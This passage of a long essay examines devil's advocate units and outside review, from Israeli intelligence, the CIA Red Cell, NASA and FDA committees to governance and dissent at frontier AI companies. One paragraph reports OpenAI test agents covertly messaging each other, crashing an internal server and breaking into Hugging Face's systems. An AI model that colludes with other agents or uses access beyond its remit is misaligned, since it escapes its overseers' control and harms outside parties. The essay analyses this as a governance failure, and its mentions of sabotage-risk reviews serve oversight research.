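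Aman's researchers were hostile to the unit's early papers. In one, Haim Yavetz argued that Egypt still kept war as an option and was misleading Israel while it prepared the political ground. Gendelman writes in *Zero-Sum Intelligence*, citing a book by Ephraim Lapid, that the researchers rejected the paper and attacked Yavetz personally. Aman's director, Shlomo Gazit, angrily reminded them that they had dismissed the possibility of war just before the last one. But Egypt signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the researchers may have been right about Egypt's intentions.

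Three authors with intelligence experience published a history of the unit in 2023. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, a review from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), they found that the unit's fortunes rose and fell, and that it was most effective when Aman's director trusted its head. Attempts to copy the unit in the Mossad and in Shin Bet, the domestic security service, largely failed. Constant criticism strained relations with the researchers, and the unit was too small to keep up with everything they read. The authors judge the unit by whether it makes researchers compete harder over what the evidence means, not by whether its own assessments prove correct. That standard is fair to a critic whose job is to oppose, but under it the unit could count as a success even if it never changed a decision.

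*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that by 2023 the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head nevertheless challenged the accepted view that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. He wrote to all senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He made the same case in a speech at an annual intelligence assessment on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. His superiors did not act on the warnings, and Hamas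 attacked on 7 October.

The officer described his warnings in a December letter, when he already knew the outcome, though the two September papers can be checked. He also seems to have expected something smaller than an invasion. A Channel 12 headline that Hanauer and Connell cite quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts".

A unit that exists to raise unlikely dangers will raise many that never happen, so its warnings are weak evidence. Suppose that Hamas had a 1% chance of attacking in any given month, and that the unit would warn in 80% of months with an attack and 20% of months without one. A warning would then raise the chance of an attack from 1% to about 4%. A general could still reasonably think an attack unlikely, but a 4% chance of a massacre is enough to justify small precautions, such as moving more analysts to Gaza, where only three people in the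 local division were following Hamas's ground forces. Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, later said that an hour's warning would have changed everything.

People with direct evidence had no more success than the official critic in persuading their superiors. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas had trained for an attack plan that Israel had already obtained. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. A senior commander threatened to court-martial a border sentry if she kept talking "nonsense".

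Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger devil's advocate unit would have persuaded the leadership. They may be right, but a bigger unit might have had time to find the sergeant's evidence and combine it with the political argument made by the unit's head. The chief of staff was the first senior leader known to have asked for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza, and did so in the early hours of 7 October.

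Aman's next director, Shlomi Binder, reportedly decided to make the unit an independent division equal in standing to the research division, according to Gendelman. That would give the critics more staff and rank, but leaders could still ignore them. Dozens of intelligence reservists have complained to the state comptroller that the army silences dissent, as Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports. The army's first investigations did not cover how it had handled intelligence about Hamas's attack plans since 2018. The chief of staff later assigned that subject to a panel led by a retired general, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*.

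### The CIA Red Cell and the 2004 law

American intelligence agencies also failed to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In a joint report two days before it began, they judged major hostilities unlikely. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff to design a regular way of challenging the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) traces what became of the idea.

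The staff tried devil's advocates on three occasions and interviewed the managers who would have to work with them. Most opposed a formal system. Some said a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everybody knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies didn't believe. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. The study concluded that the versions managers would accept were generally the least likely to have any effect.

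In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed, as a compromise, appointing a devil's advocate only when an estimate was unusually important or controversial, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. This largely answers Carver, since a critic who will often be wrong is still worth hearing if the error they might catch is serious enough. Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on the proposal.

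Another disaster, the attacks of September 2001, revived the idea. Two days later, George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally, and it was running within days. The CIA Red Cell sat outside the main analytic offices, and its papers were meant to provoke thought, not to give an authoritative assessment. This freed its writers to speculate but also gave readers an easy reason to disregard the papers.

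Marchio counts the Red Cell as a success and notes that it closely resembles the options that seemed most acceptable in 1974. By the 1974 study's reasoning, that resemblance is a reason for doubt. The Red Cell was about a year old when the intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. One of its declassified papers, from March 2003, considers what would follow if Saddam Hussein went into exile. The question was useful to policymakers, but the paper did not test whether he had the weapons.

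The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence and made the office responsible for alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'", of the agencies' conclusions. Under a 2007 directive, analysts were to include alternatives "where appropriate". A legal duty is harder to drop quietly than one director's initiative, but analysts can comply by adding a paragraph that readers ignore. In 2011 the director's office abolished the senior post responsible for warning, reasoning that every analyst was responsible for it. Hanauer and Connell report that analysts receive little or no training in warning.

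In 2005, a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure called for formal groups of contrarians who "must be licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not always push towards a harder line, which it saw as Team B's flaw.

### The bin Laden compound

By the spring of 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there, but nobody had identified him. According to Peter Bergen's book *Manhunt* (2012), the CIA's lead analyst put the chance that he was there at about 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Morell thought the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger.

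Shortly before the decision to raid the compound in Abbottabad, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had a few analysts who were new to the case review the evidence that Osama bin Laden was there. Their lowest estimate of the probability was about 40%. Leiter told President Barack Obama that even this was far better than anything the government had had in ten years. Obama said the odds were about even, and he ordered the raid.

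The reviewers had the same evidence as the original team and no loyalty to its theory, and the president heard their conclusion directly. A leader can avoid wasting such a review by deciding in advance what probability would be too low to go ahead.

A wide spread of estimates is also no reason to settle on 50%. The average of 95%, 60% and 40% is 65%. An average isn't always the best summary, especially when everyone has read the same file, but unlike a default of 50%, it uses the estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that the officials confused the probability that bin Laden was there with their confidence in their estimates.

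Bin Laden was there, but that is weak evidence that the 95% estimate was the best, because it was only about 2.4 times as high as the 40% estimate.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In *Red Team* (2015), Micah Zenko describes Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US military's Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002 to test new ideas about fighting. It cost about $250 million. The command chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead the opposing "Red" force. Van Riper expected the Americans to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He struck first with missiles and small boats, and sank more than a dozen ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

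The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. They also told Van Riper to leave some of his air defences exposed and not to fire on aircraft bringing in American troops. He stepped down as commander in protest partway through the game. The command announced that the exercise had supported its main ideas, although it acknowledged in its own report that the limits on Red had eventually made the ending scripted.

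The organisers had a good reason to restart. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises, and stopping after the first attack would have taught them nothing about the rest of the campaign. But the organisers could have refloated the ships and still let Red fight freely. If they needed a scripted ending for training, they should not have used that part of the game as evidence that the ideas worked.

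Van Riper had been given a real chance to win, and at first he did. The exercise's weakness was that the command that had developed the ideas also chose the critic, set the rules and announced the result. An outside referee could have recorded the first defeat as a finding before anyone changed the rules.

### NASA before and after Columbia

NASA had outside critics long before it lost the space shuttle Columbia. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety. He was worried about the long-term effects of postponed spending, not the next few flights. NASA didn't have to follow the panel's advice.

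On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers requested images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) also found that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

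The board recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding and the power to approve or refuse any exception to a technical requirement. Unlike in every arrangement described so far, the programme would have needed the critic's consent. NASA created a version of this authority, along with an engineering centre that could run its own tests. All the members of the old advisory panel resigned in September 2003 after criticism from Congress, which later gave the panel a new mandate.

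A disagreement in 2006 showed how much influence the new system had. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam from one part of the fuel tank might again break off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He explained publicly that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two officials did not appeal. Discovery returned safely.

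The process was much better than in 2003, although one safe return doesn't prove Griffin right. The objections reached the person who made the decision, he had to answer them, and his answer addressed the danger the critics had described.

### What famous cases leave out

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they make critics seem less effective than they are. Suppose a unit objects to 10 intelligence estimates that each contain a serious error, and persuades leaders to correct 4. The 4 corrected errors leave almost no trace because they cause no harm. The other 6 end in disasters, and an inquiry into each one finds an ignored warning. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that leaders never listen, although the unit succeeded 40% of the time.

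A warning that prevents an attack can look like a mistake. If Israel had reinforced the Gaza border in late September 2023, Hamas might have called off its attack, and the head of the devil's advocate unit, who had predicted a confrontation, would have appeared to be wrong.

Inquiries can also make critics look more reliable than they were, because investigators search the files for the warnings that came true, not the mistaken ones. Suppose the same unit also objected to 45 of the 90 sound estimates. Then 45 of its 55 objections were mistaken, and leaders had some reason to stop listening.

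To avoid both distortions, researchers need a complete list of the critics' judgements, including the dull ones. Secret agencies rarely publish such a list, but drug regulators come close to doing so.

### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some new drugs and other medical products. The agency chooses the members and checks them for conflicts of interest. The members review the company's evidence and the agency's analysis, usually discuss both in public, and often vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, but the public can see when it doesn't.

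Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by refusing a product the committee had supported. When the two disagreed, the outside experts were therefore usually more lenient than the agency, contrary to the usual picture of independent experts restraining a permissive agency.

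A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), found instead that the FDA was much more likely to overrule a committee that voted against a new drug than one that voted for it. From 2010 to 2021, the agency's action matched the vote 88% of the time. It approved the drug after 97% of votes in favour, but refused it after only 67% of votes against.

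The two studies cover different years and products, which may explain part of the gap. Timing could also matter, because a company whose drug the FDA turns down can return with more evidence, so a study that follows drugs for longer will count some early refusals as approvals. The direction of disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers count the first decision or the last, and researchers studying any other review body would have to make the same choice.

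Agreement also doesn't show that the committee influenced the agency, since both read the same data and might have reached the same view separately. The FDA decides which products go to a committee, tends to send the difficult ones, and chooses the questions. A better measure of influence would compare what FDA staff thought before the meeting with what they decided afterwards.

A regulator can overrule a committee openly, as the FDA did with aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the main favourable trial was adequate evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June on the different grounds that it reduced a protein in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote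 the 2023 study. Doctors and insurers could still see from the vote how weak the experts thought the evidence was. The manufacturer announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

### Tests of structured criticism in intelligence

Artner and colleagues pointed out that there had been little evaluation of formal techniques for challenging analysis. In their assessment for the RAND Corporation, they also found, as Hanauer and Connell note, that reports using these techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports. This is encouraging, but a longer list of possibilities doesn't show that analysts judged the probability of each any better. Analysts who choose to use a technique may also be more careful to begin with or have more time.

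*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), by Chang, Berdini, the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and colleagues, raised two deeper objections. First, biases often come in opposite pairs, and a technique that counters one may produce the other. An analyst told to doubt every conclusion can become too hesitant, and a premortem can lower an estimate that was already right. Second, breaking a judgement into many small steps can make it less consistent, because analysts may differ at each step. The paper called for proper tests of whether the techniques improve accuracy.

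One such test examined the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known correct answer. Half used the technique, which they had just learned, and the others worked however they liked. The group without the technique was slightly more accurate. The test involved one artificial task and newly trained users, and it did not examine devil's advocates or red teams, so it can't show that structured criticism fails in general. In the same study, averaging several analysts' estimates and adjusting them statistically made them substantially more accurate.

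## Dissent and outside review at frontier AI companies today

Red teamers at frontier AI companies mostly test products. They try to get a model to behave harmfully, or measure whether it could help someone build a weapon, and report what they find. Someone still has to challenge the company's decisions by asking whether the tests could have missed a danger, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether the company should train, use or release the model at all.

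A company can test extensively and still do little to challenge its own decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, describes an example. In May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Staff had several warnings, but there seems to have been no one whose job was to argue for stopping the tests.

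Testing and monitoring are now routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers isolated test environments, alignment tests, monitoring and incident response. Arrangements for challenging decisions are less developed and differ between companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google executives and internal safety councils |
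| Who else can stop a release | The board; in one special case the board and a trust must both approve | A committee of the nonprofit's board | No body outside management that Google has made public |
| What directors hear of objections | Internal criticism of risk reports, after the decision; quarterly updates on alleged breaches | Quarterly summaries of staff disclosures, under California law | Quarterly summaries of staff disclosures, under California law |
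| What outsiders see | Redacted risk reports, and outside reviews of some of them | Safety frameworks and published test results | Safety frameworks and published test results |

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its released models and some it uses only internally. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go ahead. They then send the report, their decision and the colleagues' criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

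Sending Anthropic's directors the criticism itself is a strength. Under a similar rule, Kennedy would have seen the objections that Dean Rusk held back. But the directors hear the objections only after the chief executive has approved the plan. To stop it, they would have to reverse a decision that staff may already be carrying out, which is harder than withholding consent.

A company can argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models pose the same risks anyway. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report in advance. This rule is sensible because every company in a race can make the argument, and it always favours continuing. The rule has also mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors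 do. The company reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate each report promptly, protect the person who made it and update the board every quarter. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. This is necessary because the same officer approves decisions about models and receives complaints that the company broke its rules in making them. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

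This channel is narrower than the State Department's, which exists for disagreement over policy. An Anthropic engineer who thinks a release follows every rule but is still a mistake has no violation to report through it. The engineer can argue with managers or, if asked for feedback, criticise the draft risk report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of its compliance, but this covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

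A company can use a powerful model for months without selling it, so decisions about release are only part of the problem. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, but the company makes that determination itself.

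### How independent Anthropic's trust is

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, so shareholders can't simply replace most of the board. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can also stop some company decisions and calls it opaque. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check the extent of its powers or how others could take those powers away.

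The trust also lacked a board majority in October because one of its four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. The chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei would have won if the trust's three directors had voted together against him and the other two. With the fourth seat filled, he would have lost by one vote.

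Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the structure proposed in October gave the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would still elect most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, the trust protects the company's mission from outside investors much better than it protects the public from a mistake the founders and staff share.

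People at an AI company may share the same mistaken beliefs. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, pointed to "echo chambers, the Silicon Valley bubble", where people really believe that what they do is good for humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, but experts in the same article say it has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

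### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation rather than the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's power to require safety measures, including halting a release. They also obtained a promise that the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

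On paper this is the strongest internal check at any of the three companies, and the committee has used it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model many other times. According to Not For Private Gain, he reported no pushback. The dates, models and reasons are not public, nor is the number of releases the committee has reviewed. Without that number, it is hard to judge how demanding the committee is. A low rate of formal delays could suggest either a fairly relaxed committee or unusually careful staff.

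The committee's independence and resources are open to doubt. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures before the agents reached Hugging Face. The nonprofit's board oversees the company, but by September 2026 all its members except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The coalition has long campaigned against the restructuring, but OpenAI could answer most of these points by publishing a few facts.

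Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and later for the US government, has since joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he will attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the committee's second member with no duty to the company's shareholders. He also knows the subject well enough to question the staff's technical claims.

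Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team remains. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

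OpenAI had said it would update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still working out the safeguards when Astra arrived. A company that sets its standard after building the model can fit the standard to the model, much as the organisers of Millennium Challenge could change the rules once they had seen the first result.

In September, OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Holding back a flagship model is expensive, so this is good evidence that safety concerns can change OpenAI's decisions. It's weaker evidence that formal dissent can, since ordinary testing followed by an executive's judgement could have led to the same result.

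OpenAI published a second set of rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under its older, voluntary framework, the company works with third parties to test models and safeguards, while under the new one it "may" ask outside experts for input. The new framework mostly covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practice. But California can penalise the company only for breaking the new, narrower one, so outsiders cannot enforce everything OpenAI says it does.

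### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to describe because it is part of a much larger company. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. The February 2025 version named three internal bodies that might review the response when a model approached one of these levels: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. In September 2025, Google added a review of the safety argument before a model at one of these levels goes on sale, and before some large internal uses. All three councils are part of management. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, and its parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary corporate board.

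In March 2019 Google announced a panel of outside advisers on AI ethics. It abandoned the panel just over a week later, after thousands of employees protested against one of its members.

Google publishes test results for its models, and outside groups have tested some of them before release. But in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. A report published after a model's release comes too late to help outsiders question the decision to release it, though it can still inform customers.

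### What outside reviewers have found

The fullest outside reviews so far come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could become dangerous. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's claim that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could check the reasoning and see what the company was withholding from the public.

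METR reviewed two versions of the next sabotage report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. On 12 March, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

A review published in May was less favorable to Anthropic, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This does not mean that the risk is high. But because the report existed to justify a decision, the finding is close to what a decision red team should produce. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic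 to revise its public text.

These reviews compare well with most earlier examples of outside criticism. The critics saw confidential evidence, published their disagreement and got the company to revise a document. Unlike Team B, they don't appear to have been chosen to reach a particular answer. But Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR finished its reviews, so the reviews could improve the argument for the release but not prevent it. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives a reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust see the report, but it hasn't yet made this a rule.

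Outside review is also mostly optional. Anthropic requires it only if the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, calls the first condition a very high bar. The test is roughly whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has already doubled the pace of AI progress, so a dangerous model could fall well short of it.

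Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review and veto the choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not demanded one by the August risk report, and thinks it should next time. The trustees may have been satisfied with the report. They had also held the power for less than four months, so it hasn't been tested much.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, with a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies did not make METR withhold anything important to its conclusions. The assessment covered decisions that the public seldom sees, but participation was voluntary.

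I suspect the field's small size will become a problem for reviews like these. METR began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded, and several people in this field have moved between companies, evaluators and government. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. The rules don't cover shared training or assumptions, which would make reviewers' errors resemble those of insiders. But an outsider with no background in AI could easily miss the flaw that METR found. A second reviewer from another discipline, such as nuclear safety, might add more than another evaluator like METR.

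### The 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

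The evidence is mixed for the common account of this episode as safety losing to money. According to OpenAI's summary of the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry, Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and the board had acted within its authority. OpenAI never published the full inquiry. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the directors couldn't judge particular releases properly because they depended on the chief executive for information.

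The crisis also complicates the idea that staff can discipline a leader because the leader needs their work, since OpenAI's staff used that power to restore their chief executive. Many probably believed in him, and many also owned shares they would soon be able to sell at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A board with full legal authority to remove a chief executive can still lose if it hasn't persuaded the people who run the company, and this board barely explained its decision.

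### When staff take their objections outside

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he hadn't known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said that it had never taken anyone's shares back. While the terms applied, outsiders could infer almost nothing from former employees' silence about whether they had concerns.

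In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many dangerous uses of AI were legal. They asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

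Companies have moved furthest on the first request, to end agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks. Anthropic now promises that no agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns or from revealing that a non-disparagement clause exists. Company hotlines and new laws partly meet the second request, for an anonymous way to report concerns. There has been least progress on the fourth, protection for staff who go public, because few employees have a clear right to take a safety concern to a journalist.

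A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Addressing the government rather than their own managers makes sense if they accept each company's claim that it can't slow down alone, because persuading one chief executive would not solve the problem.

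Some of the most senior people at these companies agree with the dissenters. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another researcher, Marks, said in Fortune (2026) that the more senior employees were more worried, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals.

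This doesn't look much like groupthink as Janis described it. The doubters speak in public, a head of research agrees with them, and work continues. A devil's advocate who told Anthropic's leaders that AI is dangerous would tell them nothing new. The justification for continuing, that a company that stops will only hand the lead to someone worse, has been examined less. Staff, executives and investors all have reasons to want it to be true, and the outside reviews published so far have mostly covered the models' dangers.

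In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described similar worries to Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be safely released. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and they feared that the executives would choose profit over safety.

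The report is good evidence of a serious internal argument, but a poor guide to how many people are on each side. Its two dozen sources are a small part of the companies' staff, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Neither company's published reply denied the debate. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. Its point about internal models matters because some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would also move the most important decisions to where outsiders see least.

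### The legal floor

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal way to report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, whereas the State Department promises its dissenters one reply. The company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

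The Act also forbids retaliation against employees who take such concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and probably many engineers who might notice a problem. The danger must be specific and substantial and involve a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A general belief that the company is moving too fast would not qualify. The Act also does not protect disclosures to the press.

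Its maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is small for companies of this size. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits by employees are probably stronger deterrents.

In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous tool that lets staff report breaches of the AI Act outside their company. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report such breaches. It covers employees, contractors and former staff, and sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act. The law is broader than California's, but it applies only to breaches of EU law, and many of the researchers who make the important decisions work in the United States.

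Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to give the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test them. The AI Office therefore sees more than the public does. But the reports describe risks and safeguards, and a company could comply fully without recording that half its safety team opposed the release.

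The US government has had the most direct effect on releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

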